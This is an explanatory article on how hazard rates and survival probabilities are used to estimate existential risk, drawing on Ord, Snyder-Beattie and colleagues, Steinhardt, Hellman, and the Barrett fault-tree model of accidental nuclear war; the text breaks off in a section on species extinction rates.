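# Hazard rates for existential risk and their limits for long-run assessment

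## What is a hazard rate for existential catastrophe?

A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event happens at a given moment, if it has not happened before. Actuaries call the hazard rate for human deaths the force of mortality, and engineers call the one for machine breakdowns the failure rate. Philosophers and economists who study the long-term future apply the concept to existential catastrophe, a one-time event defined as human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

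Researchers usually estimate existential risk as a probability over a given period. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) put the risk at about one in six for the present century and about one in a hundred for the twentieth. Such a probability combines how dangerous each year is with how likely humanity is to reach that year. A hazard rate separates the two, and also allows comparisons between periods of different lengths.

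### The event

Authors count different events when they define a hazard rate for existential catastrophe. Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, count extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, but they model only catastrophes that humans cause, leaving out asteroids and supervolcanoes.

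In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) shows that even the seemingly simpler definition, extinction alone, needs qualification. Humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must be *premature* extinction. It also should not count as a catastrophe if our descendants evolve into a different species and carry on. Greaves therefore refines the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, but she thinks this still leaves out too much. It would exclude a nuclear war that permanently reduced humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, a totalitarian regime that took permanent control of the world, and climate change that, without bringing extinction any closer, permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support.

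The rate depends on which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. If, for illustration, extinction has a rate of 0.10 percent a year and all other permanent losses together have a rate of 0.05 percent, an author who counts only extinction will report 0.10 percent and one who counts both will report 0.15 percent, even if they agree about every fact. Ord's two figures need a little care when compared, because he describes the twentieth-century figure as the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse and this century's figure as existential risk in general.

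Some existential catastrophes are also hard to date. Extinction happens at a definite time, but Greaves points out that an observer shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. If existential catastrophe is defined by how much value humanity actually loses, people living through the event may not know whether a catastrophe has occurred. Greaves prefers a definition based on expected loss, judged when the event happens, which avoids most of this difficulty.

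### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

Let T be the unknown date of the catastrophe, counted from now. The survival probability S(t) is the probability that T is later than t, that is, that no catastrophe has happened by time t. It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. The speed at which it falls, −S′(t), gives the probability per unit of time, as seen from today, that the catastrophe arrives at t. Dividing by the probability of getting that far gives the hazard rate:

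h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

Dividing by the chance of survival matters more the further ahead one looks. With a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year, humanity has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a hundred years. As seen from today, the chance that the catastrophe arrives around then is therefore only about 0.37 percent a year, but anyone alive at that date still faces a risk of 1 percent a year. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an internal paper of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes more generally that the hazard rate does not have to decline just because few histories survive to a late date.

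A hazard rate is measured per unit of time, so unlike a probability, it can be larger than 1. A rate of 2 per century is the same as 0.02 per year. Over an interval short enough for the rate to stay nearly constant and the risk to stay small, the probability of catastrophe is approximately the rate times the length of the interval.

For longer intervals one needs the cumulative hazard H(t), which is the hazard rate added up from now to time t. In calculus terms it is the integral of h. Since −S′(t)/S(t) is the slope of −ln S(t), adding up the hazard from 0 to t gives H(t) = −ln S(t), and therefore

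S(t) = e^(−H(t))

The hazard curve plots the hazard rate against time, and H(t) is the area under the curve up to time t. An area of 0.1 means a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe by that time, 0.69 means a 50 percent chance, and 3 means a 95 percent chance, but no finite area makes catastrophe certain.

### From a century to a year

Ord's estimate of one in six implies a 5/6 chance that humanity gets through the century. The cumulative hazard over the hundred years is therefore −ln(5/6), or 0.182. If the hazard rate is constant, it is 0.00182 per year, or about 0.18 percent. Dividing one in six by a hundred gives 0.167 percent, which is slightly too low.

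The probabilities of catastrophe in successive centuries cannot simply be added, because a second century can bring catastrophe only in histories that survive the first. Two centuries at one in six each carry a total risk of 1 − (5/6)², or 31 percent, where addition gives 33. Over six centuries, addition gives 100 percent, but the true figure is 66.5. Cumulative hazards, which are areas under the hazard curve, do add. The total is 0.365 for two such centuries and 1.09 for six. The same applies to separate dangers within one period, so two independent dangers of 10 percent each make a combined risk of 19 percent. For very small risks the error hardly matters, so adding annual figures over a decade gives nearly the right answer.

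Converting the risk over a period into an annual rate assumes that the risk is spread evenly across the years, which is often a poor assumption. A risk of one in a hundred over the whole twentieth century averages about 0.01 percent a year. But Ord dates humanity's ability to destroy itself from the first atomic bomb in 1945. If practically all the risk fell in the last 55 years of the century, the annual rate was about 0.018 percent in those years, nearly twice the century's average, and zero or close to it before.

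### The Poisson process

A Poisson process is the standard model for events that arrive at random, such as radioactive decays or calls at a telephone exchange. In its simplest form, events arrive at a constant average rate λ, and events in one interval do not affect those in another. The number of events in a period of length t then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt. The probability of no event is e^(−λt), which is the survival formula with H(t) = λt.

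An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so only the waiting time to the first event matters. Under a constant rate λ, that waiting time has an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. At 0.182 percent a year, the mean wait is about 550 years and the median about 380. The process is also memoryless, which means that past survival does not change the future risk. If humanity survives the next 500 years at that rate, the expected wait from then on is still about 550 years.

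The rate may also vary with time. One then replaces λt with the area under the varying rate, and the probability of no event by time t is once more e^(−H(t)). This generality has a price. Any survival curve with a well-defined hazard rate is also the survival curve of the first event in some variable-rate Poisson process, so calling the danger "Poisson" in this wide sense says almost nothing about the waiting time. The strong claim is that the rate is *constant*, or that it follows some other stated path. (Dangers that cluster or depend on one another raise further problems for the model.)

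The Poisson model is more useful when smaller disasters can repeat and only some of them kill everyone. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* models disasters of random size that strike a fixed population at rate λ, and assumes that survivors repopulate before the next disaster. If each disaster has probability p of killing everyone, the probability of surviving to time t is S(t) = e^(−pλt). The distribution of disaster sizes affects survival only through p. If a disaster strikes every 200 years on average and one in fifty kills everyone, the extinction rate is 0.01 percent a year. Ord makes the same distinction for nuclear weapons, calling it a large exaggeration to treat the chance of nuclear war as the chance of the end of humanity.

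### The shapes of a hazard curve

If the hazard rate is constant, the survival probability S(t) decays exponentially. Its graph on a logarithmic scale is a downward-sloping straight line, and the hazard rate is the steepness of that line.

If the hazard rate rises over time, the probability of survival stays high at first and then falls faster and faster. Human lifespans follow this pattern because each person faces a small constant risk of death plus one that grows exponentially with age. Whole species seem to have a more nearly constant rate, though *Survivorship curves and existential risk* cites a fit to fossil foraminifera, single-celled marine organisms, in which the probability of extinction rises from 0.08 per million years for a species one million years old to 0.17 at forty million. According to the paper, the invention of dangerous technologies is likely to raise humanity's hazard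 rate over time too, though for a different reason than ageing.

If the hazard rate falls, the survival curve S(t) flattens. It levels off above zero if and only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner give as the condition for any chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever. If the rate falls too slowly, the area is infinite and S(t) still approaches zero. A temporary peak in the rate makes S(t) drop steeply for a while, with gentler declines before and after. An instantaneous spike makes S(t) drop in a single step.

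The table spreads one and the same century risk, one in six, over five illustrative curves.

| Hazard curve over the century | Survival to year 50 | Survival to year 100 | Rate as the century ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 91.3% | 83.3% | 0.18% a year |
| Rising in a straight line from zero | 95.5% | 83.3% | 0.36% a year |
| Falling in a straight line to zero | 87.2% | 83.3% | zero |
| Peak at year 25, over by year 50 | 83.3% | 83.3% | zero |
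| Spike in year 75 | 100% | 83.3% | zero |

All five curves enclose an area of 0.182, so a forecast that gives only the century figure is consistent with any of them. But the values in the last column differ greatly, and any forecast for the following century has to start from those values.

### State risk and transition risk

These shapes reflect two kinds of risk. A state risk accrues for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. A transition risk comes from passing through a change, such as the introduction of a new technology, and humanity incurs it once. The EA Forum article *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014); "step risk" is another name for transition risk. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid impact. Unless someone deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because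 there is an extra year in which it could hit. The article's clearest candidate for a transition risk is advanced AI.

State risk sets the level of the hazard rate over a period of time. Transition risk, in the simplest treatment, is an infinitely narrow spike in that rate. A transition with probability p of ending in catastrophe multiplies the survival probability by 1 − p and adds −ln(1 − p) to the cumulative hazard. With a constant state risk of 0.1 percent a year and one transition with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the probability of surviving the century is 0.905 × 0.95, or 86 percent. This result is the same whenever the transition occurs within the century, and uncertainty about the date only makes the drop in the survival curve gradual instead of sudden.

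The timing of the transition matters if the transition changes the risk that follows. Suppose the new technology removes the state risk once humanity has survived its arrival. Survival over the century is then 93 percent if the transition comes in year 20 and 88 percent if it comes in year 80, because the state risk lasts sixty years longer. This assumes that the transition risk is 5 percent whenever and however humanity makes the change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also study a version in which transition risk increases with the speed of technological development, so the pace matters too.

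Some dangers involve both transition and state risks. The first nuclear tests were a transition risk, while the American and Russian arsenals that followed, with many missiles ready to launch within ten minutes, are a state risk. Ord thinks most of today's existential risk from nuclear weapons probably comes from these arsenals.

### What kind of probability this is

Humanity has only one history, and no existential catastrophe has yet occurred in it, so we can't check a hazard rate for such catastrophes the way an insurer checks a mortality rate against a million policies. Ord says that these risks are too complex for simple mathematical analysis and too unprecedented to estimate from a long-run frequency. He told Andy Fitch in an interview that measuring a one-percent chance by experiment might take a thousand trials, with about ten bad outcomes. For existential risk, that leaves what he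 calls evidential probability, a judgement of how likely the event is given the best available evidence. He still gives numbers, because a phrase like "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1 to 99 percent.

A hazard rate can therefore change as we learn more, even if the world stays the same. Just after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance that it would have ended in nuclear war between one in three and one in two, and his adviser Paul Nitze put it at 10 percent. Ord believes these estimates were somewhat too pessimistic given what the two men knew. They did not know that there were already tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, or that a Soviet submarine captain had ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Taking those facts into account, Ord estimates the chance at 10 to 50 percent, roughly the same as they did.

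A hazard rate for a future year also depends on the information available when someone states it. A rate stated today for 2100 is conditional on humanity reaching 2100, but not on anything else that people will have learned by then.

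## How can the present rate be estimated when the event has never happened?

Even a count of zero catastrophes gives some information about the rate, because a long run without extinction would be unlikely if the rate were high. For natural dangers such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease, the run is very long and puts a useful upper limit on the rate. The run for man-made dangers is short, so researchers have to start from smaller disasters and near misses and ask how likely such an event is to lead to extinction.

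### The track record and natural risk

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate natural risk from the length of time humanity has already survived, which reflects every natural danger, including those nobody has thought of. They avoid listing the dangers and adding up their rates because nobody can be confident that the list is complete.

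This estimate assumes that extinction has a constant rate μ, the same for us as for our ancestors. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). For a known t, this expression gives the *likelihood* of each possible rate, which is how probable our observed survival would be if that rate were the true one. At a rate of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about two in a billion. At one in a million a year, it is 82 percent. Our survival for that long is therefore overwhelming evidence against a rate of one in 10,000 and almost no evidence against one in a million.

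The upper bound on the rate depends on how unlikely survival must be before we reject a rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each rate with a baseline of one in a hundred million a year, at which survival is nearly certain. If we reject every rate that makes survival less than a tenth as likely as the baseline does, the bound is ln(10)/t, or 1 in 87,000 a year for t = 200,000 years. If we reject only rates that make survival less than a millionth as likely, the bound is ln(1,000,000)/t, or 1 in 14,000 a year.

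| Track record | Counted from | Bound at 10 to 1 | Bound at 100 to 1 | Bound at a million to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years | Modern human fossils in Morocco | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 588,000 years | Split from the Neanderthals | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
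| 2 million years | Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The estimate of 1 in 14,000 a year is the most cautious because it combines the shortest record with the strictest standard for rejecting a rate. The estimate of 1 in 87,000 is based on the same record but a weaker standard. A species facing that rate would have a one in ten chance of surviving 200,000 years.

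The figure of 1 in 870,000 is based on the same weaker standard but counts from the emergence of our genus, so it treats earlier human species as part of our own track record. Some of them died out (*Homo erectus* after more than 1.7 million years, *Homo habilis* after about 700,000). The bound is tighter partly because a record of the genus doesn't count those losses as extinctions.

All three are upper limits, and the true natural rate may be much lower. Calculating the probability that the rate exceeds a bound also requires a prior, a view of how probable the various rates were before anyone looked at the record. A bound at 10 to 1 therefore does not mean that there is a 10 percent chance that the rate exceeds it.

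The bounds hold only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Modern conditions make it unclear whether some dangers qualify, because a disease that once would have killed off a local population can now spread by air travel. The bounds are still of some use in these cases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that anyone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound.

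### The survivorship objection

If a species needs a very long time to develop language, writing and science, then every species that does science will find a long record of survival behind it, even if it faced a high extinction rate and was lucky. Our 200,000 years of survival might reflect the time needed to develop science, and would then be poor evidence about the extinction rate.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test the objection by adding a second random date to the model, the time S at which humans become "observers", able to date fossils and analyse their own survival. They then ask how probable it is that humanity lasts beyond t, given that it lasts beyond S. The answer depends on how S behaves, and they try four models:

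- Observers arise by a single chance step with a constant rate θ, for example a mutation that makes language possible.
- Observers arise by a single chance step whose rate increases over time, perhaps because the population grows.
- Observers arise after several chance steps in sequence.
- Observers arise after a fixed time τ, with no chance involved.

For the single step at a constant rate, the likelihood of μ becomes

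((θ + μ)/θ) e^(−μt) − (μ/θ) e^(−(μ+θ)t)

If observers tend to arise quickly, θ is large and the formula reduces to the original e^(−μt). The bias grows as θ shrinks, but it is limited because the formula approaches (1 + μt) e^(−μt) as θ approaches zero. Setting this expression equal to one tenth gives μt = 3.89, compared with 2.30 for the uncorrected likelihood. The bound of 1 in 87,000 therefore loosens by a factor of 1.7, to about 1 in 51,000. The bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens to 1 in 12,000.

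The ceiling exists because, when the extinction rate is high, the few species that produce observers usually do so early. Suppose extinction typically takes 1,000 years and observers typically take a million years to appear. Almost every such species dies out before it produces a scientist. The rare exceptions produce theirs after about 1,000 years on average, so those scientists would look back on a record of roughly that length, far short of 200,000 years.

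The fixed-time model removes this possibility because nobody in it can become an observer early. The likelihood is then e^(−μ(t−τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ is 195,000 years, only 5,000 years remain, and the 10-to-1 bound weakens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200. If τ equals the whole record, there is no bound. The models with an increasing rate or several steps behave in nearly the same way when their parameters make the arrival of observers almost perfectly predictable.

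Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such predictability implausible. At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been less than one in a hundred million. Someone who uses the fixed-time model to defend that rate has to accept that humanity was this lucky to survive, while denying that comparable luck could have produced scientists within the first ten thousand years. The paper also mentions archaeological evidence that development did not follow a fixed timetable. Modern human behaviour, such as symbolic art and finely made tools, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but traces of it in Africa go back as far as 164,000 years. This evidence doesn't show that science could have appeared extremely early, but the argument requires only that the chance of it doing so was better than one in a hundred million,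 which seems hard to deny.

Extinctions of other species can be used to check the bounds without a theory of observers, since they have little bearing on whether we exist. The highest median rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for each species. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once every six million years. All of these rates are compatible with the bounds.

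One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occur every 17,000 years. That is slightly less often than the most cautious bound of 1 in 14,000 a year, but about five times as often as the bound of 1 in 87,000. Most eruptions of this size are probably survivable, though, so the estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with the second bound. The worst eruption of the past two million years was about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

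### The record since 1945

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also generalise their model to a rate that changes over time, in which case the bound applies to the *average* rate over the whole record. If the cumulative hazard over 200,000 years had been above 2.3, humanity would have had less than a 1 in 10 chance of surviving. This limits the total hazard but not how it was distributed over time. If the rate had been negligible until 1945 and 1 percent a year since, the cumulative hazard would be 0.81, well within the limit. The long record therefore cannot exclude a high rate today, and for dangers that began with nuclear weapons, the relevant record is the 81 years from 1945 to 2026.

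The same method works for a short record but gives a much weaker bound. For an 81-year record, the bound at 10 to 1 is ln(10)/81, or about 2.8 percent a year.

| Constant rate since 1945 | Chance of surviving 81 years | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 99% | 1% |
| 0.18% a year (Ord's one in six per century) | 86% | 17% |
| 1% a year | 44% | 63% |
| 2.8% a year | 10% | 94% |
| 5.7% a year | 1% | 99.7% |

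At this standard, the record rules out only rates that would make catastrophe within a century more than 94 percent likely. It barely helps distinguish between the rates that people actually argue about. Survival to 2026 is only about 2.2 times as likely at 0.01 percent a year as at 1 percent, a rate a hundred times higher. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent a year by this method would take about 2,300 years of survival.

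The survivorship objection takes a different form here. People who could do science already existed in 1945, so it didn't take another 81 years for observers to appear. In the fixed-time model, τ would be zero and the likelihood would remain e^(−μt). To that extent, the original objection doesn't arise.

But anyone who asks the question in 2026 will find that humanity has survived since 1945, whatever the rate was. If we treat the date as given, survival has a probability of 1 under every rate, so it is not evidence about the rate. If we instead consider everyone who might have asked since 1945, most histories containing such people would have ended early under a high rate, so an 81-year record again favours a low rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the second approach, taking as given that observers arose but not that humanity has reached any particular date. Their argument about early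 observers can't settle which approach is right for the nuclear age. No other species has had nuclear weapons, so there is also no equivalent of the mammal data.

This problem makes little practical difference, because the bound is weak even without a correction. It also applies mainly to extinction. A permanent worldwide tyranny would leave people alive to notice it, and most nuclear wars probably would too, so the absence of both since 1945 is ordinary evidence about how often they happen.

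### Severity curves

We can estimate the frequency of disasters, λ, one of the two factors in the extinction rate pλ, from history, at least for disasters that fall well short of extinction. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt took wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters from Wikipedia lists and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity. Seventeen events killed at least 1 percent in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of these have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2 percent a year.

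Steinhardt then looked at how frequency changes with severity. Among disasters that killed at least 1 percent of humanity, those that killed ten times as large a share were about ten times rarer. This implies a rate of 0.2 percent a year, or one every five centuries, for disasters that kill 10 percent. The same curve gives a rate of 20 percent a year for disasters that kill 0.1 percent, but he counts only 8 percent. He suggests that records may miss many smaller events, or that the true curve has a different shape.

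The number of catastrophes in the records seems to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt attributes much of the increase to better reporting. He also notes a calm period since about 1960, but his data cannot show whether it will last.

Steinhardt's estimates stop at disasters that kill 10 percent of people. Extending the line to 100 percent would give an extinction rate of 0.02 percent a year, or about 2 percent a century. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving the past 200,000 years would have been e^(−40), which is practically zero. Since humanity did survive, either such disasters were far rarer for most of the human past, which is plausible for wars and epidemics among small, scattered groups, or the line bends downwards somewhere between 10 and 100 percent.

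That gap contains hardly any evidence. Steinhardt mentions that the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago reduced the human population by 97 percent. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call the theory of a population collapse at that time controversial, and note that most other great apes show no sign of one.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, shows how badly this sort of extrapolation can go wrong even with excellent data. Researchers had compiled more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, and the death tolls followed a power law, in which the frequency of attacks falls as a fixed power of their size. Extending this pattern to an attack that kills the whole human population gives a chance of three in a billion that terrorism will cause extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this number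 very seriously, because the pattern held over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation extends it over seven more. If the frequency of larger attacks fell slightly faster than the power law predicts, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times lower.

The exponent of the power law was not stable either, varying between 1.5 and 3 within the fifty years of data. Over seven orders of magnitude, a difference of 1.5 in the exponent changes the result by a factor of about thirty billion.

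Steinhardt's line would have to be extrapolated much less far, by only one order of magnitude. This makes the arithmetic less fragile, but the disasters in that last range may differ in kind from the smaller ones. A disaster that killed 99 percent of humanity would still leave about eighty million people, many of them in places that had escaped the worst. Extinction requires something that reaches all of them or makes recovery impossible, and the frequency of famines that killed 2 or 5 percent is poor evidence of how likely that is.

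### Near misses and accident chains

Another way to estimate the rate is to study near misses. Suppose that asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth at an average rate of 0.4 percent a year. A century of records would then have a 67 percent chance of containing no hits, in which case an estimate based only on hits would be zero. Asteroids that pass close by are more common and provide evidence about the same danger. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of estimates of existential risk, gives this example, drawing on the work of the risk analyst Gordon Woo.

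Engineers extend this idea by dividing an accident into steps. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has applied the method to nuclear deterrence, illustrates it with Concorde. No passenger had died in a Concorde crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. But Concorde's tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10 percent of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that an analyst who looked at those first two steps could have seen the danger before any passenger had died.

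*Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) divides the path to a full-scale nuclear war arising from a crisis over Cuba into four steps: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. Hellman counted three possible initiating events in fifty years, or 6 percent a year. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a news report on his analysis, he gave each such event a 33 percent chance of producing a major crisis, and each major crisis a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of nuclear use between 0.2 and 1 percent a year.

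Hellman's figure for full-scale war is lower, at 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. He compares this danger to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a catastrophic failure rate of 0.0001 percent a year. The figure implies a chance of 10 to 50 percent for the last step as well. He considers the annual range a lower bound because it includes only one way for deterrence to fail.

Hellman later used a simpler argument to reach a higher estimate, about 1 percent a year. He thinks 10 percent a year is too high because nuclear deterrence, which he dates from 1955, had lasted 66 years without a nuclear war. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low because it would mean deterrence could last about a thousand years before a war became likely. If a crisis like that of 1962 happened once every 66 years, there would be about fifteen in a thousand years, and he expects at least one of them would end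 in nuclear war. His estimate of 1 percent lies between these limits, and he takes it to cover anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent.

The weak point is the lower limit, which depends on how dangerous one thinks such a crisis is. If each crisis has a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one of fifteen does is 79 percent. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk in 1962 at one in a hundred. At that risk, the chance over fifteen crises is 14 percent, and the annual rate is about 0.015 percent, well below Hellman's lower limit. Hellman had earlier put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in such a crisis at 10 to 50 percent, which gives an annual rate between 0.15 and 0.76 percent.

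The frequency of crises is also uncertain because it is estimated from a single case. For one crisis in 66 years, the standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from one every 12 years to one every 2,600 years.

Beard and colleagues complain that Hellman chose the evidence for his 2008 analysis so as not to appear alarmist. In his later chapter, Hellman stops erring on the low side and says he now aims for accuracy.

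All these figures are averages over time. Hellman believes that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than 10 percent of all the risk since 1955, though it made up only 0.13 percent of the period. He uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come. His estimate rises sharply when a dangerous period is already under way. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) compares the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to one round of Russian roulette every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to one round every year. With a six-chamber revolver, the risk rises from about 1 percent a year to about 17 percent.

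### A fault tree for accidental nuclear war

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimate how often the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch its missiles in response. They use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. They add the rates of events that would each be enough to cause the accident. When an event leads to the accident only under certain conditions, they multiply its rate by the probability of each condition.

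In the American warning system, a signal from one kind of sensor, satellite or radar, prompts a conference at which staff investigate it. If a second kind of sensor confirms the signal, they call a threat assessment conference. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, a missile attack conference follows and the president has to decide whether to launch. The president may have half an hour at best, and almost no time if the missiles appear to come from a nearby submarine. The paper assumes that the Russian system works in roughly the same way.

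In a crisis, a less serious alarm could also become dangerous if staff failed to explain it in time. The tree includes a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other, but this contributes little to the total.

The main inputs for the model are as follows.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a US–Russian crisis begins in a given year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% |
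| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Lower-level false alarms | 43 to 255 a year, from American data for 1977–1983 |
| False alarms serious enough for a threat assessment conference | None in four of those seven years, two a year in the other three |
| Chance that leaders launch after a serious false alarm | Estimated from the absence of any such launch |

The last row also requires a probability for something that has never happened, in this case a launch in response to an alarm. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update on the cases in which nothing happened. After n harmless cases, this gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). Ten harmless alarms would therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next one leads to a launch, though that figure may reflect the starting assumption more than how presidents would behave.

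The paper reports the results of running the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. The mean was 2 percent a year and the median 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent, a 350-fold range. Assuming that leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis cuts the mean by about half, to 1 percent, lowers the median to 0.3 percent, and changes the range to 0.001 to 5 percent.

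The authors put more weight on ranges and trends than on particular values. They think some of their inputs are probably too high, while the model leaves out many ways the system could fail. The absence of such a war so far also counts against the top of the range, because at 7 percent a year the chance of going forty years without one would be only about 5 percent.

A wide range can still inform a decision. In the model, moving both countries' missile submarines further from each other's coasts cuts the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, because leaders would have more time to recognise a false alarm. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, warn against dismissing this estimate for being so imprecise. They see such a high upper end as a reason to pay more attention to the danger.

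To turn any of these numbers into a rate of extinction, we have to multiply it by the chance that a nuclear war kills everyone, and no historical data bear directly on that chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues try one in a thousand as an illustration. With Kennedy's odds of at least one in three, the risk of extinction in 1962 would have been more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. They use this to support their view that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones.

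But 1962 was an exceptional year. If we spread the same odds over the 81 years since 1945, the average rate of extinction is about 1 in 240,000 a year, below both bounds from 200,000 years of survival. If one nuclear war in ten ended in extinction, the rate would be about 1 in 2,400 a year, far above both bounds. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the chance that a nuclear war would end in extinction, which is the factor we know least about.

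### How reliable are the methods?

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and gave each method an informal rating on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the available evidence. They also rated how it handles uncertainty, how accessible it is to a small research team, and how useful its results are for policy. Their ratings for the main methods were:

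| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
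| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The analytical arguments include the doomsday argument, which infers how long humanity will last from our position among all the humans who will ever live. People using it have reached estimates as different as a 20 percent chance of extinction within a century and a less than 2.5 percent chance within 5,100 years. Beard and colleagues think such arguments are at most a starting point for someone with real evidence to add.

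Extrapolation is only a little better. Lipsitch and Inglesby, and separately Fouchier, used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza research would cause a pandemic through a laboratory accident, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues include the natural extinction bound in the same broad category, but it seems to deserve a better rating than most of the other methods there, because it gives only an upper limit, and only for dangers that were present throughout the record, whereas severity curves and four-step chains are used to draw conclusions about events beyond their data.

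Fault trees score higher because they can show which part of a system is worth fixing, but they handle connections between the parts badly. For example, a crisis that makes leaders more suspicious may also make false alarms more common. Bayesian networks, which specify how the probability of each event depends on the others, can represent such links, but nobody had yet used one to study existential risk directly when the review appeared. Large scientific models, such as those of the climate or of asteroid orbits, can give the best results, but they exist for only a few hazards, and few people outside the relevant field can adapt them properly.

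Beard and colleagues found that no method did well on everything, and they advise researchers to choose one that suits their purpose and resources. They favour wider use of structured expert elicitation, in which specialists compare their reasons before giving a final estimate. Nearly half of the sources they reviewed relied at least partly on opinion, often gathered without any such procedure.

Their strongest criticism is that researchers often repeat poorly made estimates when sounder ones exist. For example, one figure for the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions still circulates widely among existential risk researchers, although volcanologists often consider it pessimistic and most other estimates are lower.

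## Where does the Poisson model fail?

A Poisson model with a constant rate assumes that the rate does not depend on how long humanity has already lasted, that disasters strike independently of one another, that every exposure is a fresh trial, and that people do not change their behaviour in response to the risk. Each assumption is false for some dangers. Some of the resulting errors overstate the risk and others understate it, so rounding the rate up does not fix them.

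### Ageing in species

If species die out at a constant rate, the share that survives to a given age falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen published more than six pages of such graphs, and most of the lines were roughly straight. This was surprising because younger groups tend to occupy smaller areas, which ought to make them easier to wipe out (Occam's Typewriter, *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis*, 2010). Van Valen proposed that a species' competitors keep adapting too, so past success never makes it safer. His later *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* restated the result, saying that the rate is constant within a group of ecologically similar species but differs between groups.

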